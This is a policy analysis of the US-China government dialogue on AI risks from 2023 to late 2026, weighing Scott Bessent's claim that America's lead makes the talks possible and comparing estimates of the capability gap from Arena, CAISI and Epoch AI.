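# US-China government talks on AI risks, and how a technological lead affects them

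## What is the claim that America's AI lead makes talks with China possible?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States can hold talks with China on AI risks because "we are in the lead". He was speaking to the American business channel CNBC on 14 May 2026, during a summit in Beijing at which President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to begin a regular dialogue on those risks. Officials of the two countries had first met to discuss them in Geneva in May 2024.

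Bessent made the remark near the end of an interview mostly about trade, oil and inflation (CNBC, 2026), when the presenter, Joe Kernen, asked how the government would handle the latest jump in AI capability. Bessent said that the United States was "the undisputed leader" and that China was "substantially behind us" but had a very advanced industry of its own, so "the two A.I. superpowers" were going to start talking. He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. The discussions could be "fulsome", he said, because the United States was ahead, and he did not think the two countries would be having "the same discussions" if China were "this far ahead of us". He added that Washington would put its own best practices and values into the arrangement and "roll those out to the world".

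Lawder, who covered the interview for Reuters that day, paraphrased Bessent as saying that Beijing was interested in guardrails because of the American lead, and that there would be no discussions on AI if China were leading. The transcript is weaker. In it, Bessent speaks only of what Washington is able to do, and says the discussions would not be the same if China were ahead. But he soon made the stronger claim himself. Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, quotes him telling the Economic Club of New York in June that the Chinese are willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". By September he was more careful. In a statement published in *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) before talks in New York, he said that the United States "remains the leader in AI" and was open to discussing "shared risks", but did not say whether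 the lead was the reason.

Bessent could be right about AI, but he has a stake in the argument. He leads US economic relations with China and helps run AI policy, and in June he used the claim to defend a policy of staying ahead. He also tends to explain negotiations by which side has more leverage. Earlier in the CNBC interview, he said that in trade the deficit country always has the better position.

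### What kind of talks, and about what

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the spring of 2026, the one drawing the most attention was Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call that announcement the turning point for the effort to restart talks. A country's "lead" is the gap between its best AI and another country's, measured in performance, months or computing power. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at around seven months.

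In government-to-government talks, officials state their government's position and can make promises on its behalf. Sandia's *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) lists the Geneva meeting as the first official one on AI and rates the results of that period as modest. In track two talks, non-officials such as scholars and former officials discuss matters their governments may later take up. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe visiting China two weeks before the Beijing summit to discuss the danger of people losing control of AI systems. They stress that they went as researchers and policy practitioners, without a government mandate. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends using both kinds of talks, with track two for the less sensitive subjects.

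Bessent's claim is about official talks. Scholars from the two countries can meet without either government giving up much, so their meetings are weak evidence about what leads the governments themselves to talk.

What the officials are trying to agree on also matters. A risk-reduction measure lowers the chance of accident or misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build. One example is the direct line for warnings of serious AI incidents, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes as part of the new dialogue. A capability limit is an agreed cap on what either side may build, train or deploy. Finke analyses one possible form, a ceiling on the computing power used to train a model, and notes that AI would still improve under it because data and algorithms would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the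 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a far stricter agreement, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states to stop all advances toward superintelligence, and each of the two could independently verify that the other complied.

Some agreements fit neither description well. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports a November understanding that covers how armed forces use AI but doesn't limit how capable AI may become.

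A lead could easily help with risk reduction and get in the way of limits. A hotline for warnings would take almost nothing from the leading side, whereas a cap on training would restrict the work in which it is ahead. Bessent's protocol on best practices would also require the leading side to give up little. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the talks were continuing while Trump rejected guardrails in public. The difference between the two kinds of measures may also explain why the talks could continue.

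### Three claims in one remark

Bessent's explanation contains at least three separate claims, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

**A lead makes talking less risky.** In talks on technical subjects, the other side may learn something useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) finds less of this risk in non-technical topics, such as risk management frameworks, definitions of "red lines", and lessons from setting up a government safety institute. Sheehan points out that working out how to test for a dangerous capability can come close to working out how to build it. He would still share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. A government that is comfortably ahead can accept a rival's gain of that size more easily than one that is barely ahead.

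If America's lead is what makes Washington willing to talk, American officials are likely to offer more exchange, and more technical exchange, when the lead is wide, and to pull back as it narrows. The claim would be weaker if they entered talks because the lead was shrinking, or if they rejected even measures that required no sacrifice while the United States was far ahead.

**The country that is behind has reason to want talks.** It might hope to learn what the leader is doing, slow the leader down, or get hold of technology. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, thinks China's real motive is to get technology. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government has long sought a dialogue on AI safety and sees it as a way to obtain what it needs to catch up. If he is right, Bessent is right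 about why China comes to the talks, but the same motive makes China a poor partner in them. McGuire expects Beijing to refuse any real constraint for as long as it believes it can close the gap, which he puts at eight months.

This claim would gain support if China became more interested in talks as the gap widened, or if its negotiators asked for things only a trailing side needs, such as relief from export controls, the US rules that restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. If China's interest stayed the same as the gap changed, that would be evidence against the claim. Public statements are weaker evidence. In May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, whom Seth quotes, described the countries as "two leading AI powers", but a government would probably say this whether or not it privately felt behind.

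**A leading China would not have talked on the same terms.** Nobody can observe this directly, and the strong version, that there would have been no talks at all, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If the leading country can safely talk and the trailing one wants to, there should be talks whichever country is ahead. In the weaker version, the terms would change, meaning whose best practices and values the two sides start from. This matches Bessent's words about "the same discussions". The Reuters paraphrase, with no talks at all, needs an extra premise that Bessent did not supply: either that Beijing behaves differently from Washington when it is ahead, or that Washington would refuse to negotiate from behind.

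The evidence here has to be indirect, such as how other governments behaved when they led in a dangerous technology, or how China behaves in fields where it already leads. China dominates the processing of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and Curi and Caputo list rare earths next to AI on the agenda for the September meetings in New York. So China does talk about at least one field in which it is ahead. Minerals are a loose analogy for frontier AI, but the example is some evidence against the idea that China would avoid talks if it led.

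The claim is also hard to test, for two reasons. First, Bessent said that the lead makes talks possible, which treats it as a necessary condition. Long periods in which America led and no talks took place would therefore not refute him, though they would make the lead a poor predictor of when talks happen. Serious talks held when neither side was ahead would be stronger evidence against his claim. Second, he has never said how big the lead must be. "This far ahead" could mean any gap or only one of the present size. McGuire agrees that being ahead is useful but thinks the present gap is too small to produce an agreement worth having.

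### Rival answers

There are other explanations for the same facts. One view is that the leading side has the least reason to accept limits, because it has the most to give up. Another is that agreements come with parity, when neither side has an advantage large enough to change how it bargains. A third is that shared danger matters more than who is ahead, so governments talk when something frightens both of them.

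Trump's words fit the view that leaders avoid binding themselves. In ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), a report from September, he tells reporters who asked about slowing or regulating the industry that America is ahead of China and that he wants "to keep it that way". NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence think tank, similarly argues that regulations, particularly those China proposes, would probably disadvantage the United States disproportionately. When the two presidents met in Washington later that month, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported some openness to boundaries from Xi and none from Trump. This is hard to interpret because it fits both the view that leaders resist limits and Bessent's view that the side behind is the keener one.

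The idea about parity comes mostly from accounts of Soviet-American nuclear talks and does not apply straightforwardly to AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause in AI development between two countries, finds that an equally capable rival that secretly breaks the deal leaves the other country less time to respond than a weaker one would. Equals can keep such an agreement only if a cheater would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage.

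As for shared danger, McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, recommends reciprocal risk reduction as a practical starting point for great powers. A Chinese scholar summarised in the newsletter aisafetychina would likewise keep to narrow areas where "risks are clearly shared". Bessent's interview also partly invoked shared danger. He said the protocol was meant to keep powerful models from non-state actors, and that is a problem for both governments whoever is ahead.

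The explanations do lead to different expectations about what happens when the gap changes:

| Explanation | If the American lead grows | If it shrinks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lead makes talks possible (Bessent) | Washington stays willing and China becomes keener | Talks become harder to hold, or their terms less American |
| A leading side has least reason to bind itself | Washington resists limits more | Washington becomes readier to accept limits |
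| Parity brings agreements | Agreements on limits move further off | Agreements on limits come closer |
| Shared danger matters more than rank | Little change without a new scare | Little change without a new scare |

The start of the 2026 dialogue is not enough to show whether America's lead made the talks possible. Mythos was the clearest sign yet of how far ahead American companies were, but it also alarmed banks and governments about what criminals might do with such a model. Because the lead and the shared danger both grew in the same month, separating their effects requires evidence from other periods and technologies.

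## What have the two governments discussed and agreed since 2023?

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI at seven main meetings since November 2023. Five were summits, where the presidents spent most of their time on other subjects. The other two, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026, were sessions on AI itself. The meetings have produced a promise about nuclear weapons, a standing dialogue, a channel for warnings about AI incidents and, by the American account, an understanding about military decisions, but none of these limits AI capabilities.

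The main evidence is the readouts, the summaries that each government publishes after a meeting. The governments write them separately, and they can differ greatly. Twice in 2026, one side announced a result that is missing from the other side's readout.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

The official talks go back to 15 November 2023, when President Joe Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, during an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They spent more of the meeting on fentanyl, Taiwan and contacts between their armed forces than on AI, but agreed that their governments should hold talks on it. The White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and make it safer, while Beijing listed an AI dialogue among several new channels between the governments. Neither side gave a date or an agenda.

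Officials needed six months to arrange the first meeting, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired it with two Americans, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council. According to the Chinese readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs published in English, China also sent people from its science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The other Americans came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, and neither country's list of participants includes a defence ministry.

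The two sides compared their views of AI's risks and their approaches to governing it, and discussed how to promote it for economic and social ends, according to Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Each side also raised a complaint that appears only in its own readout. The United States raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", according to *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*. China objected to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI, a phrase that covers export controls, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*.

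They also favored different forums. China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The United States spoke of building a global consensus on safe and trustworthy systems, and of keeping communication open with Beijing as part of managing competition. Still, China co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the UN in March that year, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one in July.

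The Geneva talks ended without a new agreement. According to China, the two sides recognised that AI brings both opportunities and risks and said they would carry out what Biden and Xi had agreed near San Francisco. China's complaint about export controls only weakly supports Bessent's view of why the trailing side joins talks, because Chinese officials complain about the controls in many other settings.

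Biden and Xi reached a more substantial understanding at their last meeting, on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit in Lima, Peru. They agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Unlike the complaints in Geneva, this understanding appears in both governments' readouts, and Chinese scholars now treat it as a consensus to build on.

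The promise of human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it does not rule out AI in early warning or other parts of nuclear command and control. Neither government said what human control requires or offered a way to check it. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic and wants the two countries to look for red lines that both could accept. The promise required no change from the United States, whose policy was already to keep a human in the loop. A government well ahead in AI could make the promise as easily as one that was behind.

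### The gap in 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his government held no official talks with China devoted to AI that year. He and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, mainly to settle a trade war. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the meeting's results begins with the chemicals used to make fentanyl, Chinese export controls on rare earths, and Chinese retaliation against American chipmakers. In September 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, called it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue, given how fast the technology was moving and how many incidents frontier systems were causing (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

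Unofficial contacts continued through the gap. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, has taken part in a track two dialogue on AI and national security for seven years (Brookings' podcast episode *From Geneva*, 2026), so it began several years before the official one. In October 2025, while Trump and Xi were meeting in South Korea, American and Chinese participants in another unofficial dialogue agreed on a text, since published by the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026). It describes AI as a source of "systemic risks that no single country can address alone". According to Tsinghua CISS, scholars and retired officers can use such meetings to keep working on risk assessment, ethical norms and decisions in a crisis, and to build an expert consensus for officials to use later. In May 2026, one of the centre's scholars recommended exchanges on how to test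 AI for safety, a shared vocabulary, joint exercises and a way for the governments to communicate about AI incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the promise on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, including Britain. Four months later the governments agreed on a channel for incidents. The officials may have taken the idea from track two, but it is also an obvious one, since the Cold War hotline provides a model.

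### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Before Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026, officials were discussing how to restart official talks. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, lists the likely topics as AI systems that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military uses, and non-state actors who misuse powerful open-source tools. Bessent was leading for the United States. Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, had been involved in discussions about setting up a channel, but Washington was still waiting for Beijing to name a counterpart. The two presidents had not yet decided whether to put AI on the formal agenda.

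The two leaders discussed AI during their summit of 13–15 May. On 19 May, five days after Bessent's interview, a reporter asked about AI at the Chinese foreign ministry's daily briefing. The spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the leaders had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

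The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on 17 May, does not mention AI, and the only official text on the agreement at that point was Chinese. The fact sheet covers Iran, North Korea, two new boards for trade and investment, an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, and even the renewed Chinese listings of more than 400 American beef plants. One possible reason for omitting AI is that there was little to report, since the governments had agreed to talk but had announced no date or agenda. Another is that the administration did not want to advertise talks about AI risks while Trump was campaigning against regulation at home.

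The two accounts of the dialogue's purpose also differed. Guo spoke of promoting the development of AI and improving its governance for the good of the international community, and did not mention Bessent's protocol or non-state actors. The two accounts are compatible, but they could lead to quite different agendas.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the first round would probably take place before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September. Chen's *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) later reported that Bessent would lead the talks, and that they would be the first official talks between the two countries solely about AI since Trump returned to office.

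Ministers had some contact in the meantime at meetings of the G20, a group of large economies then chaired by the United States. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, alongside a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, according to Domino Theory. Bessent had "limited" exchanges on AI with Chinese counterparts at a G20 finance meeting. Both countries also signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, a multilateral text.

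The talks took place in New York on 20 September, led by Bessent for the United States and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, for China. China's commerce ministry called them the two countries' first dialogue on AI, evidently not counting the Geneva talks, and announced the results of an eighth round of trade consultations at the same time. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has AI in its headline, but it describes the trade exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), Bessent concentrated on creating an incident channel during that weekend's meetings.

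Diplomats and national security officials ran the talks in Geneva, but in New York the tariff negotiators, Bessent and He, took over. They meet often and can speak for their presidents more directly than a department head at a foreign ministry can. But they also negotiate over rare earths and chips, so either government could hold up progress on one subject to get its way on another. The AI dialogue might also end if the trade truce collapsed.

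Trump and Xi met at the White House on the morning of 24 September, during a state visit that lasted from Wednesday to Friday. Wang Yi, He Lifeng and the senior party leader Cai Qi attended with Xi. The fullest account of what the presidents said about AI is the Chinese readout, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, by the Xinhua reporters 李 and 颜 (2026). In it, Xi describes both countries as major AI powers that compete but can also cooperate, and says they should develop their own strengths rather than guard against each other. He proposes that they continue the dialogue on risks and benefits and work together against the misuse of AI, and he wants humans to keep control of the technology. Trump, whose reported remarks are shorter, says that AI matters for the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

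Some of this politely restated old disagreements. When Xi said that the two countries should not guard against each other, he was probably referring to export controls, which China had criticized more openly in Geneva. His remark about misuse came closest to what Bessent had wanted in May, although Xi did not mention non-state actors.

The governments announced what they had agreed at the end of the visit, in separate statements. The White House text came out late on Friday 25 September in Washington and the Chinese one on the 26th. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, which are only a few sentences long:

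| | White House | Chinese State Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
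| Incidents | Agreement to set up a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Agreement to set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The most visible difference is the name. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's replacement for "artificial intelligence", a term he had said he disliked, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. The SI Dialogue therefore covers the AI that exists now. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement and Xinhua's bulletin on the agreement, *Urgent* (2026), use "AI" throughout. Xi may have accepted that Americans would use the new term without agreeing that China would.

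The difference over dates is smaller, but it became important. A meeting in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the governments count the one in New York as the first.

The two passages are nearly the same in substance, and both give few details. The governments promised to exchange views and to set up a line for warnings, but did not say who would chair the dialogue, how often it would meet or what it should produce. Berkowitz notes that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. In September the governments had agreed to build the line, but there was no sign that it existed yet, although some people compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

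The two September statements contain none of the American best practices and values that Bessent had promised in May. They set no standards at all, and China did not even adopt the American name. If the United States used its lead to set the terms, the statements don't show it. This is only weak evidence against Bessent, though, because an agreement to exchange views has few terms for the stronger side to dictate. Negotiations over which models need testing, or what counts as a dangerous result, would be a better test.

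The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. The memorandum is independent of the AI channel. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two presidents getting along.

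### Plans for the next round

The best public description of what China expected next is an early October post by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the post's writer that time had been very short in September, and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The post describes three possible subjects. The first is a common way of classifying AI risks, including what counts as a "major" risk and when a model is seriously out of control. The second is a set of rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The third is China's wish to participate fully in discussions of AI and for more countries to have a say.

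The reporting rules would go well beyond the September text, which has no deadlines or penalties. The account often floats positions that suit Beijing, so this may be an opening bid more than an agreed agenda. The bid is still notable because China's government is generally assumed to be interested mainly in catching up. American companies build most of the strongest models, so a strict duty to report incidents could fall more heavily on the United States and give China useful information about American systems, though it would also require China to disclose its own failures.

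Bessent gave the American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of the technology. The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Exchanging best practices is a more modest aim than the one he announced in May. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, but did not promise a separate meeting of officials.

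### The Shenzhen summit, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, southern China, where Xi was hosting the APEC summit. The meeting lasted about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Cai Qi, Wang Yi and He Lifeng again attended for China, joined by Huang Kunming, another senior party official. Bessent had travelled with Trump. Relations over technology were tense because three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

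Bessent presented the main result on CNBC the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He ranked this among the major achievements of the trip. Lawder and Chiacu quote him describing the agreement in two ways: that humans must be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that both sides agree "no major military operation" should start without a human involved.

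The first reading would cover a drone choosing a target or a missile defence system deciding to fire, where armed forces are under pressure to let machines act faster than people can. The second would cover only the decision to begin a large operation, which no government is likely to hand to a machine anyway. The second reading seems more likely, because Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Even this narrower promise is broader than the Lima one, which covered only nuclear weapons.

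No Chinese text confirming the understanding has come to light. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xinhua's Chinese-language readout (杨 and 王, 2026), contains nothing about military decisions. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against the security risks of AI and make sure that it always stays under human control. Bessent could have taken that general principle, or something Xi said about it at the meeting, as an agreement about the military. Xi and Trump may also have agreed on military decisions and Beijing chose not to publish the agreement, perhaps because its armed forces had not approved any wording.

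The two governments' public readouts from Lima contained the same promise. The only account of the Shenzhen understanding comes from an interview with one official, who gave two versions of its scope. Until China confirms the understanding or the governments publish a text, it is safer to treat it as an American report of what Xi accepted than as a commitment by China. Without agreed wording, Washington would find it hard to complain of a breach.

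In September, Xinhua reported Trump talking about "artificial intelligence". In the November Chinese readout, he proposes more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence" (超级智能), while Xi still says "artificial intelligence". So Beijing was willing to print the American term when attributing it to Trump, but still did not use it as its own name for the subject.

The only joint result in the Chinese readout is the presidents' agreement to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a "constructive" relationship "of strategic stability". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reports this agreement. It is unclear whether the plan will cover AI.

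Trump and Xi sounded less alike when they spoke about AI to the wider group of APEC leaders in Shenzhen that week. Trump told the leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That headline and the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) both contrast Trump's position with Xi's call for cooperation on safety.

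### The missing November round and the Miami meeting

It is doubtful that officials held the separate talks that both governments had promised for November. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting under the new dialogue would be and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* Her answer suggests that the foreign ministry, which chaired the Geneva meeting, does not run the new dialogue.

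On 17 November, two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the round as "due". Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A week later, after the summit, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next exchange as set for November. No report of a separate meeting had turned up in the English or Chinese press as of 5 December.

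The governments may have decided to count the Shenzhen summit as the November exchange, which would be consistent with Bessent's promise that the summit would advance the dialogue. If so, the presidents and their advisers had to discuss AI in an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan, Iran and farm exports, which is too little time to agree on how to classify AI risks or what to report. Or the round may have been postponed, as diplomatic meetings often are.

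The two governments may also have held an AI meeting without announcing it. Their new Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry made this public only on the 19th, according to Ng. An AI meeting in the last days of November could likewise be disclosed later. Even so, the trade talks were further along, with the board arranging a working group on agriculture while the AI dialogue had no public date, agenda or list of members.

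As of 5 December, Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their agenda is already full. Lawder and Chiacu expect the two leaders to settle tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods and the future of the trade truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027.

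## How far ahead is the United States, and does China agree?

American companies still make the strongest AI models, but estimates of their lead over Chinese companies in 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months. China is much further behind in chip-making. However, developers on one large online marketplace now send more work to Chinese models than to American ones. The choice of measure matters for Bessent's claim because each government negotiates based on how large it believes the gap is, and the two sides tend to quote different figures.

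### The Arena rating

The most widely quoted figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first in March 2026 with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

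With a 39-point gap, people would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. The higher-rated model's expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the gap in points. In early 2023, OpenAI's best model led Google's by 205 points, which implies a share of more than 75%.

Stanford HAI also gives the gap as 2.7%, a number that Chinese writers often repeat. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, uses it to argue that the gap has basically closed. But the percentage means very little because these ratings have no natural zero. Arena could subtract 1,000 points from every model without changing who beats whom, and the same gap would then be 8.4%.

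The rating also doesn't measure what either model can do at its best. People vote on answers to whatever they ask, and if both models answer well, the vote may come down to style. Two models with a 56% win rate between them could be nearly equal at everything, or only on ordinary questions, with just one able to break into a company's network. Companies can also tailor their models to Arena. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that some companies test variants privately, and that training on Arena data raises scores on Arena-style tests.

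The gap between the countries is also not much larger than the gaps between American companies. OpenAI's best model had 1,481 points in March, closer to ByteDance's score than to Anthropic's. The gap between the countries has not shrunk steadily. In February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek was only five points behind the top American model.

### Months behind on harder tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

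CAISI tested American and Chinese models on the same tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated each model's capability and each task's difficulty together, assuming that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. This put all the models on one scale, where DeepSeek's model matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

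On this scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the American model in the Arena example, scored 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds were about three times as good. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 460 points above DeepSeek, so its odds were about 14 times as good as DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. In one mathematics competition, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. A company can train for a public test, sometimes unintentionally, because the questions are all over the internet, but it can't easily train for a private one.

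CAISI is not neutral, since it belongs to the department that runs the export controls, and outsiders can't rerun its private tests. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it has since reported smaller gaps. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was similar overall to an American model from the previous December and matched one from February in cybersecurity. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month later. A joint study with CAISI's British counterpart, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models.

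Private researchers get similar numbers. Epoch AI, an American research institute, combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. It has also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between the two countries may be smaller in 2026, though this finding doesn't compare them directly.

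### Why the estimates disagree

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) used two indexes to estimate how far Kimi K3 was behind the leading US models. It was about a month and a half behind on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives a lot of weight to short coding problems and everyday office tasks. It was four to five months behind on Epoch AI's index, which accounts for how hard each test is. Both estimates could be right, because Chinese models have caught up more on common tasks than on difficult ones.

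The two kinds of measure can show opposite trends. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Also in May, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported the CAISI result as a sign that China was losing ground. One reason for the difference is that percentage gaps shrink when tests become too easy. If both countries' models score above 95%, the gap can't exceed five points, even if one country's models are much better at harder work.

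The size of the American lead also depends on whether models that the public cannot use are counted. Claude Mythos Preview, open only to selected organisations, was not included in a public ranking, but CAISI tested it. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos scored 57%. Counting Mythos nearly doubles the American lead on that test. Including it makes little difference in mathematics, and GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on CAISI's other cybersecurity test.

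In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same strength, so that advantage was hidden for only about two months. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back still stronger models because of legal uncertainty. If so, public comparisons understated the lead that month, although Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

"Months behind" usually means how long ago the United States had what China has now. By that definition, Mythos had no effect on Kimi K3's score, because Kimi K3 matched much older American models. The phrase can also mean how long China will need to reach what the United States has now. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models reach the level of Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. This forecast is uncertain, but it is probably closer to what a government wants to know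 when it decides how safe its lead is.

| Measure | Chinese model and date | American lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes on Arena (Stanford HAI) | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, March 2026 | 39 points, or 56% of comparisons |
| CAISI's tests (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI's tests (CAISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 1.5 months |
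| Epoch AI's index (scaling01) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

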